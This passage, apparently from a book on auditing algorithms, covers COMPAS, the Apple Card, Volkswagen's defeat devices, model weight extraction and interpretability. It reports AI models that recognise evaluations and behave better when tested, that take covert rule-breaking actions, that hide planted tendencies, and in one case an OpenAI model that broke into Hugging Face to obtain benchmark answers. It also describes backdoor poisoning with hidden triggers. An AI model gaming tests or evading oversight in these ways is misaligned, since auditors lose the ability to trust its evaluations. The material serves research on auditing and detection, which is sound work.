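An auditor may also want to know how a model tends to behave in general, and some experiments suggest that models can report this. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to show a particular tendency, such as making risky decisions. The training examples showed only the choices, without describing them as risky, but the models could describe the tendency when asked.

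A model could describe its own tendencies without observing how it decides. Training on risky choices may change something general in the model that makes both its choices and its descriptions of itself bolder. According to the same paper, later work found that a single pattern of activations could account for this kind of self-description. The model's report is still useful to an auditor who suspects a planted tendency, but the AuditBench models show that training can also teach a model not to disclose one.

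Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information missing from the records.

Others have not found such an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues' models, for instance, learned to predict each other as well as themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, so it may predict itself best without any special access to its own workings.

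Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test with 12 models and nine sets of situations. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's actual behaviour, averaged over all the tests.

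| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The result resembles the one from the job applicant's file. Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it slightly better. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

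The test also measured how much the models differed from one another. They mostly found the same exam subjects hard, so self-knowledge could hardly have helped them predict their own accuracy. They differed widely on tasks that required following a company's policies, but their answers about themselves predicted little there either.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Binder's. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can work out its answer to one prompt while processing that prompt, but that no single computation contains the frequency of a behaviour across many situations. They also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

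### Telling real access from a good guess

A correct self-report shows privileged access only if an outsider with the same evidence couldn't have produced it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a self-report that failed this test. Comsa and Shanahan found that a language model could write a sentence and then correctly say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues then gave the prompt and the sentence to a different model, which guessed the temperature just as well. Both models could tell from the style of the text.

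A model's report on itself may also be more reliable than an outsider's prediction only because that outsider is weak. Song and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which the report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applied a similar check to several published experiments, using a simple formula fitted to a numerical representation of the input. The formula did as well as the models' self-reports, so those reports could have come from the input alone.

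*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a second condition, that the model must compute something about its own processing. Binder's result may not meet it. Suppose researchers ask a model whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel. The model could work out the answer, see that it is "Oslo" and reply "yes". This is an advantage over an outsider, but the model has only run the process and looked at the result. It may know as little about why it chose "Oslo" as the shoppers knew about why they chose their stockings.

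Researchers can examine the process more directly by changing a model's internal state without changing the text. In concept injection, they find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as the sea, add it to the activations while the model handles an unrelated prompt, and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Someone who saw only the prompt could not know that a concept had been injected. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models can detect that something has changed without being able to identify the change.

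Noticing a foreign concept is also much easier than stating the criteria for a decision. To test whether the bank's model can state its criteria, researchers could change how it represents the guarantor internally while keeping the letter the same. If the verdict changed, a model with real access to its reasons should name the guarantor, then stop when the researchers undo the change. A model that only guesses from the letter would give the same explanation both times.

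## Auditing systems in use

An auditor of a court's risk score or a car's engine software has no planted rule to compare with the inferred one. The owner may forbid queries or change the system after people complain, and some systems behave differently during a test.

### COMPAS and the effect of age

COMPAS scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They run from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe, keeps the exact formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a 2016 investigation into whether the scores were biased against black people. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 who had received a score before trial and searched court records to see who went on to reoffend. They couldn't run COMPAS themselves, so they couldn't change one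 answer on a questionnaire and see whether the score changed.

The table comes from their counts for defendants with two years of follow-up. A "higher" score means 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Got a higher score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Got a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
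| Reoffended, among those with a higher score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica saw bias in the second and third rows. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion and argued for the comparison in the last row, where a higher score means roughly the same thing for both groups.

Both sides could be right about the numbers, because the rows depend on each other. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of people with higher scores who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders who get a higher score. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher score is then

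p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Even if v and s were both 60% for each group, the result would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because p differs. As long as p differs, only a score that makes no mistakes of this kind could be equal for both groups on all three measures.

These error rates don't show whether COMPAS uses race, because a rule based only on age and criminal record would also produce unequal rates if the groups differed in age and record. To separate these factors, the reporters fitted a surrogate, a logistic regression, to the scores of 6,172 defendants. It used race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of earlier offences, type of charge and later reoffending to predict whether a defendant got a higher score.

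In this model, being black added 0.477 to the log-odds of a higher score. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no earlier offences and did not reoffend, this raises the probability of a higher score from 18% to 26%. ProPublica's widely quoted figure that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison. The figure depends on the choice of defendant. For the same man with five earlier offences, the probability rises from 45% to 57%, a relative increase of only 26%.

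Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found a problem with the age bands. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score that multiplies the defendant's age and age at first arrest by negative weights, and adds positive amounts for violence, breaches of earlier sentences, and problems with work and education. In this formula, only the two age terms can lower the score, so the lowest score at any age should belong to someone with no record who has just been arrested for the first time.

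Rudin and colleagues plotted everyone's raw score (which Northpointe converts to the scale from 1 to 10) against age and looked at the lower edge of the points. If the formula was right, the edge would be straight, but it was curved. On the general score, the edge fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. On the violence score, it fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 after 48.

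The researchers did not have the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about drug use. If those answers vary with age, an ordinary regression will attribute some of their effect to age. The lower edge avoids this error as long as the data include, at most ages, at least one person with the lowest possible risk on everything else. The researchers could check this condition for most of the criminal record but not for the missing answers.

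The three age bands put people of 26 and 44 in the same group, although their general scores differ by about 0.8 points on the fitted curve. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. If they were also younger within a band, part of the effect of age would have appeared in the regression as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are known.

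That weakens the claim about the rule, but the unequal error rates remain. It also doesn't prove that the rule ignores race or factors correlated with race. An error of half a point is large, and the missing answers about work could well differ between the groups. The paper also cites an analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that identified, among all the models that imitate COMPAS well, those that depend most and least on race. If several such models fit the records about equally well, we can't tell from the records which is right.

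Northpointe's staff replied that the formula in the guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the company does transform age, as they had conjectured. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, while they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, COMPAS scores began to show a clearer relationship with criminal record, so their earlier finding that the record hardly mattered may have come partly from an error in their data. In their 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues had also wrongly stated that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, which they corrected to the three age bands in the published version.

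Someone could have settled the question about age by submitting the same questionnaire several times with different ages. Queries might also have explained some strange individual scores. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible score for violence, and Rudin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the formula or a typing error was responsible.

### Complaints about the Apple Card

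In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Many people concluded that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, discriminated against women.

Comparing a husband's and wife's credit limits is an imperfect counterfactual test for sex bias, because spouses share a household but can differ in other ways that matter to a lender. One may be named on the mortgage while the other isn't, or one may have several credit cards and the other only one. The couples who came forward were also not a random sample, since a couple in which the wife got the higher limit had no reason to complain about bias against women.

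Within days, the bank also changed the evidence by reviewing both wives' files and raising their limits to match their husbands'. Repeating the comparison with these two couples after that would have shown no difference, whatever rule the bank was using for everyone else.

The state's financial regulator had access to records and data that the couples lacked. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a review of several thousand pages of records, interviews with applicants and both companies, and a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The regulator looked for disparate treatment, which means judging women by a different standard on purpose, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking policy that leads to unequal results. It found no evidence of either kind of unlawful discrimination. Men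 and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

At the regulator's request, the bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the Department. Its reasons included credit score, debt, income and missed payments. The law requires a lender to explain a refusal but not the size of a credit limit, so the bank hadn't had to give customers these explanations. The regulator criticised this lack of transparency and thought it had caused much of the confusion.

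The investigation is much better evidence about the bank's rule than the tweets were, but its conclusion covers only applicants with "equivalent credit characteristics". If couples usually put the mortgage in the husband's name, the wife has a shorter credit history, and a rule that never considers sex will still offer her less credit. The regulator acknowledged that unequal access to credit is a systemic problem and that its findings about one card don't show otherwise.

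### Volkswagen's two sets of behaviour

American regulators tested diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a standard procedure that every manufacturer knew. They were in effect repeating the same query, and Volkswagen's diesels passed.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, attached measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software to recognise the official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal standard. The agency's formal notice, quoted in Scientific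 American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, stated that the software's inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

The road measurements showed that the cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. Britain, France and Germany later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the standard. These manufacturers didn't hide that their cars sometimes reduced emission controls. They claimed that the law exempted them, and some exemptions are valid, for example when a car is climbing a mountain. High emissions on the road could therefore come from a car that recognised the laboratory test, which was clearly cheating, or from one that reduced its controls under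 heavy load, which may have been legal.

Reading the software could distinguish these cases. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, analysed the code in engine control units. Car News Cafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes* reports that they tested about 900 versions and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such software, in more than 400 of them, over eight years. The Volkswagen and Fiat cars they studied both used a Bosch control unit. According to a UC San Diego news release, car manufacturers enabled the code by entering particular settings. The same program could therefore behave differently in two cars, so an auditor had to read the settings as well as the code.

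Contag and colleagues wrote that official emissions testing created the opportunity for defeat devices because it treated the car as a black box and always took the same form. Regulators can vary the tests without seeing any code. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions control using only vehicle tests, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes cars.

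### Language models that recognise tests

In the Volkswagen case, engineers wrote the software that recognised the test. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many examples of both tests and ordinary requests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

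The models in that experiment were asked directly whether they were being tested, but some models also bring it up unprompted. According to the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor.

A model can remark that something looks like a test without behaving any differently, so these figures alone don't show that tests give misleading results. Two experiments from 2025 provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that seemed to represent being tested, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Special training had reduced these in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%,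 but the researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests.

By 2026, models' ability to distinguish tests from real use had become a practical problem for auditors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this behaviour had become more common. That year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research had found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. According to the card, however, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence either way.

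Models can also spoil a test without treating it differently from real work. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark. Someone who saw only the score could have wrongly taken it as evidence of skill at the tasks.

Suppose the bank's language model treats two groups of applicants equally whenever a letter looks like a test, and otherwise refuses one group 10 percentage points more often. If it recognises every letter from the auditor as a test, the auditor will infer a rule of equal treatment that holds only for test letters. Sending more letters of the same kind won't show how the model treats real applicants. The medical AI in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* posed the same problem, since the records contained no information about patients whose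 blood pressure had never taken the relevant value.

A gap in loan approval rates between two groups is harder to detect if the model recognises some of the auditor's letters as tests and treats both groups equally in those. If it recognises 80% of the letters, the average gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. When about half of all applicants get a loan, the auditor needs roughly 200 letters from each group to detect a 10-point gap and roughly 5,000 from each to detect a 2-point gap. An auditor who stops at 200 per group will probably report that the model is fair.

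The auditor can compare test results with records of real decisions, as the road measurements did for cars. This works best for frequent behaviour and may not help with rare, dangerous actions, which people want to detect before they happen. The auditor can also make tests more realistic, or repeat them while changing the model's internal state, as Anthropic did. But finding no sign that a model recognised a test is weak evidence that it didn't, because it might recognise the test without writing that down.

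### How much access an auditor needs

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, recommended it as the minimum. These positions are compatible, but the two papers disagree about how often an auditor should get more access.

Cen and Alur list several practical advantages of auditing a system through queries. The company doesn't have to reveal its code or data. The same audit works on systems built in different ways and still works after the company replaces the model. It costs less than a full inspection, so an auditor can repeat it often. Unlike records of past decisions, it can also cover situations that haven't happened yet. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but they think auditors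 often don't need access to the whole development process.

They also propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which someone decides beforehand what to presume and how much evidence would overturn it. Suppose a regulator presumes that a lender is fair and accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation. It will then wrongly accuse about five of every hundred fair lenders and miss unfair lenders whose bias is too small for the test to detect. If the regulator presumes unfairness instead, the lender has to supply the evidence and may have to open its files to do so. The access an audit needs therefore depends on the question and on who has to prove what.

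Casper and colleagues worry more about failures that ordinary queries don't reach. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Auditors who have the model's weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, and they can train the model further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. The paper also answers the objection that such access would leak trade secrets. Auditors could run any analysis they liked on the company's own computers without being able to copy the weights, or could work in a secure room under legal duties of confidentiality. The paper recommends that auditors state in their findings what access they had.

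Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, accepts both arguments and recommends matching an auditor's access to the purpose of the audit. For instance, an auditor testing whether further training would remove a model's safeguards needs the weights to carry out that training.

The cases support this view. For COMPAS, query access alone would have been a large improvement. On small prediction models, GPT-6 Astra found planted relationships equally well with queries and with weights. The Apple Card investigation depended on the bank's data about applicants, and the published findings don't suggest that the regulator needed to examine the scoring program's internals. Volkswagen is the strongest case for Casper and colleagues' position, because the software recognised the official test. Language models may present the same difficulty, but their weights are harder to read than engine code,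 and internal tools often added little in AuditBench. An auditor who has the weights may therefore still fail to find the rule.

### What regulators can demand in late 2026

A regulator's access depends mainly on the industry and the place. New York's financial regulator could obtain Goldman Sachs's records without an AI law because it already supervised the bank. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after that, with a public summary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes this audit as a test of whether a tool's results differ between groups, so it may not reveal the tool's criteria.

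The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can also order them to provide access to their databases and algorithms and to explain both. The law gives some outside researchers access to data as well.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a model that may pose a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses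 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers cover much of what Casper and colleagues asked for, but the mention of source code fits engine software better than a language model, whose decision criteria are in its weights. The phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to include the weights and activations. If an evaluation used only an interface, the system could recognise that it was being tested, as in any other black-box audit.

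## Reading the rule from the weights

An auditor who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input, which amounts to having a private copy to query. But the rule isn't explicit in the weights, so the auditor has to work out which parts of the network matter, what they represent and how they combine.

### Recovering weights through queries

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a small network's weights using only queries. Most of these attacks target networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. As one input rises, the network's output follows a straight line until some neuron's total crosses zero, where the line bends. Attackers change the input in tiny steps to find these bends, then work out the weights from where the bends lie and how much the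 slope changes at each one.

Suppose a network has one neuron and computes 2 × ReLU(3x − 6). The observer sees an output of zero up to x = 2 and a slope of 6 after that. But 6 × ReLU(x − 2) gives the same outputs, so no query can show which weights the network has. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a network's function stays the same if the weights into a neuron are multiplied by a positive number and the weights out of it are divided by the same number, or if the neurons in a layer are reordered. The loan screener's fifty middle neurons can be ordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways.

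Attackers therefore aim for a network that computes the same function up to such changes, according to *Normal Alignment* (2026). They can't ignore a neuron's sign, because reversing it makes the neuron active exactly where it should be inactive.

According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), early attacks fitted surrogate models to a model's outputs and didn't recover its weights accurately. Methods that use the bends do much better. One was 220 times more accurate than an earlier attack and used 100 times fewer queries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (November 2026) extended the approach to one complete transformer block, of the kind that language models stack many times.

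These attacks need favourable conditions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as inputs, and that the network calculates with high precision. If a screener accepts only "yes" and "no" as inputs, an attacker cannot look for a bend between 0 and 1. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) also warns that an attacker who recovers 99% of the weights may get fewer than 99% of the outputs right, because some weights matter far more than others.

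Even an attacker who recovers the whole network still has to work out its rule.

### Steps of a structural reading

Researchers who try to get from weights to a rule usually go through some version of these steps:

1. They find the components that matter. They can disable a neuron, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see whether the verdicts change. Or they can run two forms that differ only in the guarantor answer and copy the neuron's value from one run into the other. If the verdict changes too, the neuron carries information about the guarantor.
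2. They say what each component represents, by checking which inputs make it active.
3. They follow the connections to see how the components combine.
4. They write the result as a program or a formula.
5. They compare the program with the network.

Suppose that only one of the screener's fifty neurons affects any verdict. Its weights are 2 for an income, 1 for a clean record, 1 for a guarantor and 0 for everything else, and it passes on the amount by which the total exceeds 2. The program is then "approve if 2 × income + record + guarantor is more than 2", and the auditor can check it against the network on every possible form. The auditor also learns that the screener adds up points instead of looking up a stored file, which they could not have learned from any query.

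Trained networks are rarely this simple, because one neuron may take part in several computations and one computation may involve hundreds of neurons. If two neurons do the same job, disabling only one changes nothing, just as removing the guarantor changed nothing for an applicant whose income was enough.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went through all of these steps for a network that adds numbers modulo 113. When a sum reaches 113, the count starts again at 0, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and roughly 225,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

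The network places each number on a circle. For a number n, it computes cos(wn) and sin(wn), the coordinates of a point at angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 1, the number 100 lies at 318.6° and 50 lies at 159.3°. The angles add up to 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, the angle of 37. Passing 113 means going round the circle again, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

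The network stores coordinates, not angles, so it adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then uses a third identity to give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. But the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. A wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

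To find the circles, the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a series of numbers into waves, to the weights that give each input number its coordinates. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The researchers then looked at how the network turns the activity of its neurons into scores. It combines that activity in ten ways, one cosine and one sine for each circle. For the cosine at k = 14, the combination came out as

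44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

plus smaller terms. This is very close to 44 times the first identity, which the network had learned from examples of sums alone.

Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to test this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the answers much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The full formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Most of the remaining 5% seems to be noise, since the network does better without it, so the formula describes a slightly less noisy network than the real one.

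During training, the network first memorised its training pairs, then gradually built the circular method, and finally dropped the memorised answers. It answered the training pairs correctly almost from the start, so someone who queried only those pairs wouldn't have noticed these changes.

### Two algorithms for the same sums

Similar networks don't always learn this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They called this algorithm the Pizza and Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock.

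Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. The midpoint lies at angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, so its direction gives the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero if the two points are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the first pair's sum, 8, from the second's, 10.

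| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the two points | adds their angles | takes their midpoint |
| Operation it needs | multiplication | absolute value |
| Score for answer c | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Weak point | none of this kind | pairs that are nearly opposite |

Pizza networks make up for their weakness on nearly opposite pairs by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle isn't on another. With only one of its circles, a Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

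Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on its design. A standard transformer has a component called attention, which combines information from different parts of the input and can be used to multiply. The standard network learned the Clock. The researchers fixed the attention in the other network so that it couldn't help with multiplication, and that network learned the Pizza.

An observer who sees only the final answers can't tell a Pizza network from a Clock network, since both get the sums right. An observer with grey-box access to the scores can, because in a Pizza network the right answer scores lower when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the scores depended on the difference between a and b. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

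*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and together the groups leave only one answer. That seems a fair description of what the networks have in common, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed account, because only the Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite pairs.

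### A network turned back into code

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could do some of this work just by reading the weights as text. Given the 17,253 weights of a trained network and no tools, it answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. It could also write the weights of a new Breakout network directly.

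Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute started testing these claims a day later. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Astra could write such networks and recognise the original games. They then asked two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other a separate session of Astra, to translate a Breakout network that Astra had written into Python. The agents also had the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network, and a later check showed that they had complied.

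Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Both agents concluded that two neurons track the ball's direction, four compute the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. One agent took about six minutes and the other about four.

This is a complete structural reading, but the network was unusually easy to read. Astra had designed a strategy and translated it into weights, leaving about 96% of them at zero and making many of the others so large that the neurons work as on/off switches. A network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights, and they are typically around 0.08, compared with 10 in Astra's network. In Wiener's terms, Astra's network is closer to a white box, although the agents had to work out the strategy themselves.

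### What models read in trained networks

The first-layer weights of the trained game networks form a rough map of where things appeared on the board. Each network received a 10 × 10 grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labelled each type of input. Weights from squares where nothing appeared during training stay close to their small starting values. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, computed such a map in three lines of Python, and it shows Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom row.

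To test whether Astra could read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and fires by pressing "up" and "down".

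Astra read each network three times and always recovered the layout, including the nine holes in Whac-A-Mole. An earlier network with less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it failed to recover most of the mechanics. It wrongly inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them, and it never worked out that the spaceship fired the bullets. In one of three readings of the shooting game, it inferred with 64% confidence that "up" and "down" fired shots, because both had strong weights even though the player never left its row.

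These gaps matter to an auditor because a decision rule has to connect a network's inputs to its actions. Astra could locate the moles but could not identify which action hit them.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights and saw a similar pattern. Opus 5.5 was good at calculations on the first and last layers. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, it found the weights that separate vehicles from animals.

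Opus 5.5 apparently got the class names from memory, though. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were in different positions. Opus 5.5 found the four vehicle outputs in their new places but still named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it called cars and trucks deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. It also mistook another network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, for a classifier of animal photos. That network's output for trees responded strongly to a green feature, and Opus 5.5 labeled the output "frog".

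The weights did influence the model's answers. Given two networks with the same shape and the same prompt, it correctly described one as trained on colour photos and the other on grey strokes. Ahmed also ran most of the tests only once, and multiplying 125,000 weights may be too much for any reader without a calculator. Still, the experiment shows that correctly naming a famous dataset is poor evidence that a model has followed a network's computation.

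### Poisoned models and hidden triggers

Reading weights would be especially useful for finding behaviour that an auditor doesn't know how to trigger. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights, some of them on poisoned data that taught them to write gibberish after a certain keyword. They gave Astra a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and asked which was poisoned. They also tested it on pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Astra could read the files but couldn't run code.

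| What Astra had to pick out | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 choices right about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of any ability. Guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, though all 32 choices involved the same four adapters.

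Astra never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In its ten successes, it found that the poisoned model had learned something about several rare tokens, while the clean model had learned almost nothing about them. It took those tokens for the trigger, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish. Astra had found a real trace of the poisoning and inferred the wrong rule from it. Since Astra was told that one model in each pair was poisoned, these tests don't show how often it would flag a clean model.

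The original MIT experiments had a similar result. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra failed all four times it tried to tell from the weights alone which of two language models had learned to flatter its users. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right three times out of three, which guessing would achieve one time in eight.

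### Training a model to read weights

A language model trained to read weights might do better than a general-purpose one. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a model with three billion weights to read transformers with only about 2,000. They first trained it to predict a small transformer's output. When it had to compute a whole block of the transformer at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach without using that block's weights. The researchers then had it do one multiplication at a time, with ordinary code handling the steps in between, and it reached 99% on transformers it hadn't seen before.

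The oracle could read the weights but couldn't carry out a chain of operations on them internally. The same limitation may explain why Astra missed the mechanics of the games and why Opus 5.5 looked closely only at the outer layers.

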